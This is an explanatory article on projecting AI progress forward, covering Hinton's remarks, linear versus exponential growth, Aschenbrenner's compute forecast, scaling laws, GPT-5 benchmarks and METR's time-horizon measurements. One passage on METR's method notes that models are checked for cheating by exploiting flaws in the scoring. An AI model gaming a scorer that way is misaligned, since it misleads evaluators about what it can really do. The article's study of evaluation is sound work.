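# Projecting recent AI progress forward: why the same five-year trend alarms some researchers and not others

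## What does it mean to project five years of AI progress forward?

Projecting AI progress forward, or extrapolating it, means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in a future year by assuming that their recent pattern of improvement continues. Geoffrey Hinton described this briefly in May 2023, when he told The New York Times (2023) that he had quit his job at Google and wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said people should compare the technology with what it had been five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary."

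Since 1972, Hinton has worked on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data instead of following a programmer's rules. In 2012 he and two of his students at the University of Toronto built one that learned to identify flowers, dogs and cars in photographs, and that work led to today's chatbots. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. But he made his remark in a newspaper interview, and he did not say how to measure the difference or how far forward to project it. The answer depends heavily on both.

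### The models of 2018 and of 2023

Around 2018, according to The New York Times, several companies, including Google and OpenAI, began training neural networks on very large collections of text. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June of that year, just under five years before the interview, and Google followed with BERT in October. After further training for each task, these models could label a film review as favourable or hostile, or judge whether one sentence followed from another, but nobody could hold a useful conversation with them. At the time, Hinton thought the approach was powerful but inferior to the way people handle language.

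By the spring of 2023, the comparison was with GPT-4. Hinton later described it, in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, as "a not very good expert at everything". A user could ask about an obscure point of British tax law and get a better answer than 99% of the population could give. Hinton had also asked it, when it had no web access, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4 answered that the two have very different time and energy scales, but that both are chain reactions. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb generates neutrons faster as it produces more of them.

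Hinton once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or further. By 2023 he had dropped that estimate, telling MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). His case rested partly on how much AI had changed in five years and partly on his new suspicion that digital networks might in some ways work better than brains.

### Four steps in two sentences

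Taken apart, the inference has four steps, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the others:

1. Measure what AI can do at two dates.
2. Treat the gap between the two measurements as an amount.
3. Assume that the rate of gain continues.
4. Say what the projected level of ability would mean for people.

Researchers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. They usually test frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, because comparing the best model of one year with a mediocre model of another would be a poor measure of progress. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, gives an example that spans two model generations, meaning two major releases in one developer's series. The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski gave OpenAI's models some classic questions about theory of mind,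 the ability to work out what another person believes or feels. GPT-3, from 2020, got 40% right, and GPT-4 got 95%. The exact size of that gap depends on the scoring. In the version of the study Kosinski published in 2024, a model had to get a whole group of matched scenarios right to earn credit for any of them, and GPT-4's score fell to 75%.

Adding the original difference of 55 percentage points again would give the next model generation a score of 150%, which is impossible. GPT-4 was already near the maximum score, and a percentage can't measure what a better model can do beyond the test. Projecting the difference forward therefore requires a scale without a ceiling, and some reason to think that a step higher on the scale represents as much progress as a step lower down.

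Ability may not be a single amount. Hinton himself expects AI to overtake people "one area at a time" (StarTalk podcast, transcribed by Singju Post, 2026). He said in February 2026 that AI was already much better than people at chess and Go and at knowing a lot of things, but not quite as good at reasoning. On that view, there are many differences of different sizes to project forward, and a forecaster who averages them into one number has to decide how much weight to give chess relative to reasoning.

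The word "scary" belongs to the fourth step. Hinton's fears in the 2023 interview included chatbots going from complementing paralegals, personal assistants and translators to replacing them. By October 2026 he was saying that perhaps one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety tests if models kept improving quickly and began to help develop their successors, according to an interview summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). Such conclusions depend on assumptions about employers, legislatures and how AI systems will behave. Past scores don't supply those assumptions, so two people who agree on every point of a chart can still disagree at this step.

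### The same difference or the same multiple

The third step involves a choice that is easy to miss. Suppose that some measure of AI rose from 1 to 10 over the past five years. "The same again" can mean that it gains another 9, reaching 19, or that it grows tenfold again, reaching 100.

| | Five years ago | Today | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same difference again (add 9) | 1 | 10 | 19 | 28 |
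| Same multiple again (times 10) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The first row shows linear growth and the second exponential growth. Both pass through 1 and 10, so those two measurements cannot decide between them. A third measurement could, since halfway through the first five years the linear rule gives 5.5 and the exponential rule gives about 3.2. Hinton's recipe as he stated it has this gap, because he asked his listeners to look at only two dates.

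Forecasters usually describe exponential growth by its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. For a quantity that grows by a factor *r* over a period *T*,

doubling time = *T* × log 2 / log *r*.

A tenfold rise in 60 months gives a doubling time of 60 × 0.301, or about 18 months. Researchers also tend to draw such growth on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, such as 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this chart, and linear growth as a curve that flattens. A reader who sees a straight line in a chart of AI progress needs to check the axis to know what "more of the same" would look like.

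"Take the difference" sounds like the first row of the table, but Hinton has since reasoned along the lines of the second. In December 2025 he said on CNN, as Fortune (2025) reported, that AI becomes able to complete tasks twice as long about every seven months, and that in a few years it would be able to do software jobs that now take a month of labour. His estimate is consistent with that rate. A month holds about 160 working hours, so getting there from one-hour tasks takes a little over seven doublings, or 51 months. If AI instead gained another half hour every seven months, as it did in going from half an hour to an hour over the last seven, it would take about 185 years to reach month-long tasks.

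Hinton measured progress over years, while others measure it over model generations or increases in training compute, which is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Compute grows with both the size of the network and the amount of data, so a network ten times as large that learns from ten times as much text needs roughly a hundred times the compute. Hinton now thinks that scale was the main thing missing in the 1980s, when his networks disappointed him. He told the Valence audience that it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse" to say then that they would work if they were a million times bigger and had a million times more data. By the same rule of thumb, that would have required roughly a trillion times the compute.

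The choice of unit matters when the pace of investment changes. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute helped one generation of models improve on the last. If the next hundredfold increase takes twice as long to pay for and build, a projection based on years will be too high, but one based on compute may still hold.

### The same comparison at the end of 2026

Five years before December 2026, ChatGPT was a year from release. The frontier language models of late 2021 wrote fluent paragraphs but often got arithmetic word problems wrong that schoolchildren can solve. OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, could write a short function from a short description, but a programmer then had to check it and fit it into a larger program.

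Frontier models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Huxiu reports that when Hinton discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, the model designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results within minutes, work that would once have taken about a week. Hinton still had to choose the problem and judge what the results meant. Models have advanced further in mathematics, going in five years from unreliable schoolwork to questions that professional mathematicians had not settled. In Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, Hinton points to recent AI advances on the conjectures of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of open problems.

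To apply the recipe to the programming example, suppose that a short function takes a programmer five minutes and that the tasks of late 2026 take one eight-hour day. (These are round figures for illustration; careful measurements of task length need many tasks and many timed human workers.) The difference is 475 minutes, and adding it again means the models of late 2031 handle jobs of just under two working days. The multiple is 96, and applying it again means they handle jobs of 96 working days, which is more than four months of one person's labour. An employer might hardly notice the first change, but the second would cover many entire projects. Both projections start from the same two observations, so people who disagree about whether the projection is alarming may simply be using different rows of the table.

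### Hinton's fog

In the first week of June 2026, on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast*, Hinton compared predicting the future to looking into fog (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). He said one can see clearly for a few years, "maybe one or two years", and beyond that "you have no idea" (seven and a half minutes into the video, according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*). The fuller wording in Mind Revolution shows that he was speaking of things that grow exponentially, and he said only that AI "may be growing exponentially".

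He had already used the image in late 2024, a few weeks after his Nobel Prize, when he explained its physics to the Valence audience. To a driver following another car at night, its taillights dim with the square of the distance, so at three times the distance they are nine times fainter. Fog, however, removes a fixed fraction of the light with every yard. If 100 yards of fog let through a tenth of the light, 200 yards let through a hundredth and 300 yards a thousandth. A driver who sees well at 100 yards expects to see something at 200 but may see nothing.

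In a forecast of exponential growth, a small error in the growth rate compounds with each period. If two forecasters agree about today's level but one assumes a doubling time of seven months and the other nine, their forecasts will differ by about 30% after one year, by a factor of nearly four after five years, and by a factor of 14 after ten. Both forecasts also assume that growth stays exponential throughout, which neither forecaster knows.

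The fog comparison is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remark. If we can see clearly only one or two years ahead, then in May 2023 someone could project the trend to 2025 at most, not five years forward to 2028. The 2031 figures in the programming example are also well beyond that range. Hinton seems to accept this. He told Kantrowitz that nobody ten years ago would have predicted the present state of AI, and that the one thing he would say about the next ten years is that they will bring something nobody can predict now.

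This uncertainty is no reason for calm, because progress could turn out faster than expected as well as slower. Hinton has been wrong in both directions. In 2016 he predicted that hospitals would not need radiologists within five years, and he now says he was off by a factor of two or possibly three. But he also says that in 2010 even neural network enthusiasts would not have believed that anything like GPT-4 could exist within 14 years.

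## How do researchers forecast from the jump between model generations?

Some forecasters start from two models rather than from two dates, as Hinton does. They work out what developers put into the newer model that the older one lacked, then estimate when developers will have added that much again. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known forecast of this kind in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

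### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner began by describing the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences but barely count to five. GPT-3, from 2020, was like a child in elementary school, able to correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4, from 2023, was like a smart high-schooler because it wrote and debugged code and beat most high school students on their own exams. He admitted that the analogy was "highly imperfect".

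He then used orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, to measure the inputs that went into the change. Based on public estimates, he calculated that training compute grew by 3,000 to 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude.

Algorithms had improved too. A training method that needs a tenth of the calculations to reach the same result has the same effect as ten times the compute, so Aschenbrenner counted both on one scale, called effective compute. The factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. For example, 10,000 times the compute (four orders) and a tenfold gain from algorithms (one order) make 100,000 times the effective compute (five orders). He estimated that algorithms contributed one or two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

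The rest came from making better use of existing models, which Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling". Developers trained models on people's ratings of their answers, had them work through problems step by step, and gave them tools such as a web browser. On one set of tasks that require a model to act on its own, such changes raised the score of the same underlying GPT-4 from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought these gains were at least roughly as large as the others, but he found them hard to express as an amount of compute and left them out of the total.

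| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Better use of the model (not counted) | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent that works alone |

The forecast column comes mostly from extending two trends. Compute for frontier models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithms had contributed about another half. At that combined rate, the almost five years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027 would add about five orders of magnitude. About five orders had also separated the preschooler-level model from the high-schooler-level one, so Aschenbrenner expected another gain of that size, ending with models that outperform people with PhDs.

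He also argued that, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over years. If AGI might need anywhere from three to ten more orders, a pace of one order a year puts all of those possibilities within a decade. If the pace later drops to one order every five years because spending can't keep growing so fast, the remaining orders would take several decades. Situational Awareness therefore forecasts that AGI will arrive either fairly soon or possibly much later, with the most likely single year before 2030.

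### What the scaling law predicts

The count would mean little if more compute did not reliably make models better. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers can measure how wrong its predictions are. Some of that error is permanent, since no one can predict exactly what a person will write next. The remainder, the reducible error *L*, falls as training compute *C* rises:

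*L* = *aC*^(−*b*)

Researchers find the constants *a* and *b* by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. With *b* = 0.05, close to the value that OpenAI researchers reported in 2020, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining error, so 100,000 times the compute cuts the error by about 44%, and about a million times the compute halves it.

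These are small returns on enormous increases, but they have been very regular. Aschenbrenner estimated that the trend held across more than 15 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

The formula can predict that the next model will have 44% less reducible error, but not whether that model will be able to run a research project. To predict that, Aschenbrenner relied on a loose analogy with the last jump. It is loose because a preschooler and a student finishing high school are about 13 years apart, and another 13 years produce a 30-year-old who may or may not be able to do machine learning research.

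Situational Awareness partly answers this in a note, which points out that test scores can also follow smooth curves. OpenAI had shown such a curve for programming problems across a millionfold range of compute, using the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. That is real evidence, but OpenAI could fit its curve to smaller models' results on an existing test. No comparable series of results existed in 2024 for the job of an AI engineer.

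He used another example against sceptics, but it also shows a weakness in the method. In 2021 the researchers who created MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high school students, found that the best models solved about 5% of them. They looked at how scores rose with model size and concluded that bigger budgets alone would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue". About a year later, Google's Minerva solved 50%, partly by trying each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. The 2021 researchers were far too pessimistic because they extrapolated from scale, while much of the gain came from other sources.

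### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations, roughly three times as many as GPT-4, though the plausible range runs from no increase to about ten times. GPT-4 had taken nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year would have meant an increase of about 16 times over those 29 months, so GPT-5's raw compute was well below his trend.

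GPT-5's abilities did not fall short in the same way. Epoch AI compared the two steps by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete successfully half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second step was smaller but took less time. On average, the horizon doubled every 6.6 months over the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and every 6.2 months over the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so the pace, if anything, picked up slightly.

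GPT-5 disappointed many people. New Scientist reported that on many benchmarks it improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI forecasting, called GPT-5 an incremental step on benchmarks and "a 'meh' in vibes for experts" (Wildeford, in *GPT-5*).

Part of the trouble was that test scores have a maximum. GPT-4 and its rivals already scored close to 90% on MMLU, a set of high school and college exam questions. Epoch AI found that most of the tests on which GPT-3 had earned a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. To compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it had to use different tests for each, choosing ones on which the older model struggled.

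The releases in between had more effect on how big the step felt. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4 the public saw few new models, and when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 it ran on technology that was already nearly a year old. After GPT-4, as Obsolete describes, competing companies began to release models almost as soon as they had trained them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of 24 points. But OpenAI had released o3, which scores 147, less than four months before GPT-5, so someone who had been using o3 saw a gain of three points.

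In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI attributed OpenAI's small increase in compute to better returns from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after first training it on huge amounts of text. Post-training used to take about a hundredth as much compute as the initial training. Around September 2024, developers learned to use it to make "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimated, very roughly, that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the initial training. So OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Competition left it too little time to do the same at the scale of GPT-4.5, a larger model it had released in February 2025.

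Researchers know about that tenfold saving only because they have compared the scores of models with and without the techniques. Adding it to Aschenbrenner's count as one more order of magnitude of effective compute would make the total look much better, but effective compute would then describe a gain in ability after it had happened, so it couldn't also have predicted that gain.

### Version numbers, years and compute

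A model generation is a convenient unit because everyone has heard of GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is also an unreliable one, as the ECI scores of OpenAI's models show:

| Step | Months between releases | ECI points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23.5 | 11.4 | 6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 28 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 12 |

Each of the three rows covers half a version number. The middle row looks like a sudden burst only because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and the numbering does not include o1 and o3.

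Companies also choose the names after they have seen how good a model is. OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 under the code name Orion, and according to reporting by The Information, summarised by The Decoder, its progress stalled before it was good enough to be called GPT-5. Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI also considered the name for o1 and o3. If a company holds back a new number until it has a large enough improvement, then naming partly explains why every generation brings a big jump, and the pattern is of little use for predicting how long the next jump will take.

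Measuring progress by calendar time avoids this problem. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, leaving out reasoning models, and another to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which did not sort models by type, found that frontier progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. The size of that speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

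The models of 2026 have roughly kept to the faster line. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 in April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher in June. The frontier had therefore gained 12 points over GPT-5 in ten months, which is half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 in about a third of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in July, and no model released by mid-August beat Claude Fable 5. By then the frontier was about two points below Epoch AI's line, within its margin of error. GPT-6 came out too late to be in this data.

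Comparing models at equal compute instead shows how much better developers have become at using the compute they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers an unusually clean case because it built its reasoning model R1 on top of its earlier model V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 calculations and R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 in total. R1 used 18% more compute and scored 140 on the ECI, up from 133 for V3. V3 had already scored higher than the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. A forecaster who looked only at the size of training runs would have missed both gains.

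### The objection in "AI scaling myths"

On 27 June 2024, a few weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI scaling myths". They had written most of it before his essay appeared, but its argument applies to the core of his method. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

Their main argument was that users care about whether a model can do new things rather than how well it predicts the next word, and no law guarantees that new abilities will keep appearing as prediction error falls. If models mostly learn tasks in their training data and can't go far beyond them, progress will flatten once the data covers every task it is ever going to cover. They granted that finding a measure that rises smoothly would make new abilities predictable, but said such measures are hard to find for tasks that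 combine several skills.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that a trend can stop without warning. Aircraft speeds levelled off in the 1970s, when airlines came to value fuel efficiency more, and processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, when chipmakers decided that further increases cost too much for too little benefit. They expected AI developers to face a similar business decision. Customers already wanted cheaper models more than bigger ones, and good training data was getting harder to find. There might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

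Aschenbrenner could accept much of this. He had allowed for "a very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of data, and he never claimed that scale alone would be enough, since he expected much of the progress to come from better use of models. But he differed on the default assumption. He wrote in Situational Awareness that after more than a decade of steady improvement in algorithms, the burden of proof lay with anyone who thought it would suddenly stop.

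By the end of 2024 the objection looked strong. Three news reports in quick succession had described disappointing results from larger models, and in December Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor published an essay on whether AI progress was slowing down. They were right about scale, at least for a time. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. But reasoning models had already begun to appear, and scores rose faster than before.

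Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison to clock speeds is a good one, though not quite in the way they meant. Computers kept getting faster after clock speeds stalled because engineers turned to chips with many processors working at once. Extrapolating computing power would have worked much better than extrapolating clock speed, which would have been badly wrong. Since GPT-4, extrapolating benchmark scores would likewise have worked much better than extrapolating training compute. This doesn't mean that developers will find a new way to improve models every time an old one stops working.

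Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who have left leading AI companies to build something different. They now accept that larger models get better, but dispute that making models larger will lead all the way to human-level intelligence. Some suspect that language models can never represent the world as people do, and others that the way developers train them keeps them from learning as well as people.

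### The 2027 forecast in December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027, which is a year away. He described a "drop-in coworker" that could join a company remotely, learn how it works and complete a project alone over several weeks. In March, *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation for which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, found that no such coworker had arrived, though investment and algorithmic efficiency were running ahead of his predictions and benchmark results had broadly met them. It called AGI by 2027 unresolved, and more credible than it had seemed six months earlier. A *Two-Year Scorecard* of Situational Awareness (2026) also left that prediction open in June.

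Time horizons give a rough idea of the distance left. The longest that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured by April 2026 was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, though METR considers its measurements above 16 hours less reliable. A horizon of four working weeks, or 160 hours, is a little over three doublings longer. Reaching it by the end of 2027 would require a doubling about every six months, close to the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Progress may now be faster than that, because METR estimated in November 2026 that the rate of progress at Anthropic had about doubled.

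On that arithmetic his date is still possible, and much less outlandish than it sounded to many people in 2024. But a time horizon records success on only half of a set of well-defined tasks, and an employer would expect more from an engineer. The analogy with schoolchildren doesn't settle the matter either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest a more useful sign to watch for. They write that people who expect AGI to take much longer will need to revise their assumptions if AI systems show they can complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

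## How fast is the length of tasks that AI can complete growing?

The time horizons in the last section use a method that METR introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. No single exam can compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Since 2023, it has doubled about every four months.

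### Timing people and models on the same tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. METR wrote 66 of them to represent single steps in a programmer's day, each lasting between 1 and 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and the answer is clear from the file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to work out from sample files how one data format maps onto another, then write a script that does the conversion. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. A computer can score every task.

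METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asked them to complete the tasks as quickly as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. The paper draws on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's researchers estimated the human time for 21 tasks that had no measured one.

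When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people, that means multiplying the times and taking the square root, so 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. One very slow attempt therefore raises the result less than it would raise an ordinary average.

Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it write files, run code and read the results. The model tries each task about eight times (six in more recent evaluations), and each attempt either passes or fails. On tasks that produce a score instead of a right answer, the pass mark is the level that human participants aimed for or typically reached. METR also checks for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and staff review suspicious attempts.

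### Reading off the 50% point

Models pass most short tasks and fail most long ones. To find where success falls to 50%, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs downhill from near 100% to near zero:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *p*(*t*) is the model's predicted chance of success. The other two numbers, *h* and *β*, come from the fit. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the formula gives one half. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

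Take a model with a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon also follows from the formula. When *p* is 0.8, the exponential term is 1/4, so *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) is ln 4, or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 2^2.31 is almost 5. A model that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours.

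Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By early 2026 the gap had widened for the best model. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

By the same formula, the imaginary 10-hour model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. Even a few faulty tasks among them would make the result unreliable.

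The last step is to plot the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The straight line is an assumption, and *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents four statistical models that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

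These are rounded values for some of the models that METR has tested:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the time horizon grew 120-fold in 49 months, which is 6.9 doublings, or one every seven months. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew 180-fold in 35 months, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Growth was faster in the second period, although equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

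The value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction METR made to its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026. The procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. In an analysis of its modelling choices later that month, METR (2026) reported that the correction had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Twelve hours of a person's work

Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take a person. It doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 12 hours. A model that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new measurements.

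Running all night does not by itself show that an AI system has a long time horizon. METR gives the example of a thousand maths problems that each take an hour. Solving them all is a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on everything tried so far.

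The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed on every attempt at another third. Its results varied between attempts on the remaining third. When GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, asking it to try again will therefore often not help.

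METR's participants had also never seen the project before. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for a 12-hour task, someone who knew the code could finish in between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

Nearly all the tasks involve software, and horizons for other kinds of work can be very different. In a January 2026 list of common misunderstandings, one of the original paper's main authors noted that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen (METR, 2026). Models also do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length.

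### Seven months or four

METR has published several doubling times, which differ in the models and the tasks they cover:

| Models and tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
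| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | about 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | about 10 times |

The first row shows the well-known doubling time of seven months, which is an average over six years. When Kwa and colleagues published it, they already saw signs that the recent pace was faster, because o3 lay well above the trend line.

The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, but one doubling time is a fifth shorter than the other because METR changed the tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the suite METR released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower values early in the period and higher ones late in it made the trend steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably had a slightly different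 mix of difficulty.

So some of the apparent acceleration between those two rows comes from the choice of tasks. But the original suite also shows faster growth since 2023 than over the whole period, and the 89-day figure also suggests acceleration, though it is based on fewer than a dozen models. The March correction makes little difference here, because a 20% cut removes about a third of one doubling, out of the seven or more since GPT-4.

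On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the trend with new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, just inside the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023. The update is therefore good evidence that the fast pace continued through 2026, but weak evidence that it increased.

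### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 the best models were close to the top of METR's scale, where the measurements were poor. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite estimated to be longer than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She gives the 95% interval for its 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

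Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks affect the estimated horizon in odd ways. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

The reason is that a steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make it fit the data poorly. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Once METR had removed the careless failures, the fitted curve was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours, so part of the wide gap between this model's 50% and 80% horizons probably comes from the method.

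A handful of tasks can change a model's measured horizon just as much. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but about 15% are public. Leaving out the public ones cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the public RE-Bench problems, which the model was unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were genuine. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the horizon by 5% to 10%.

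On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

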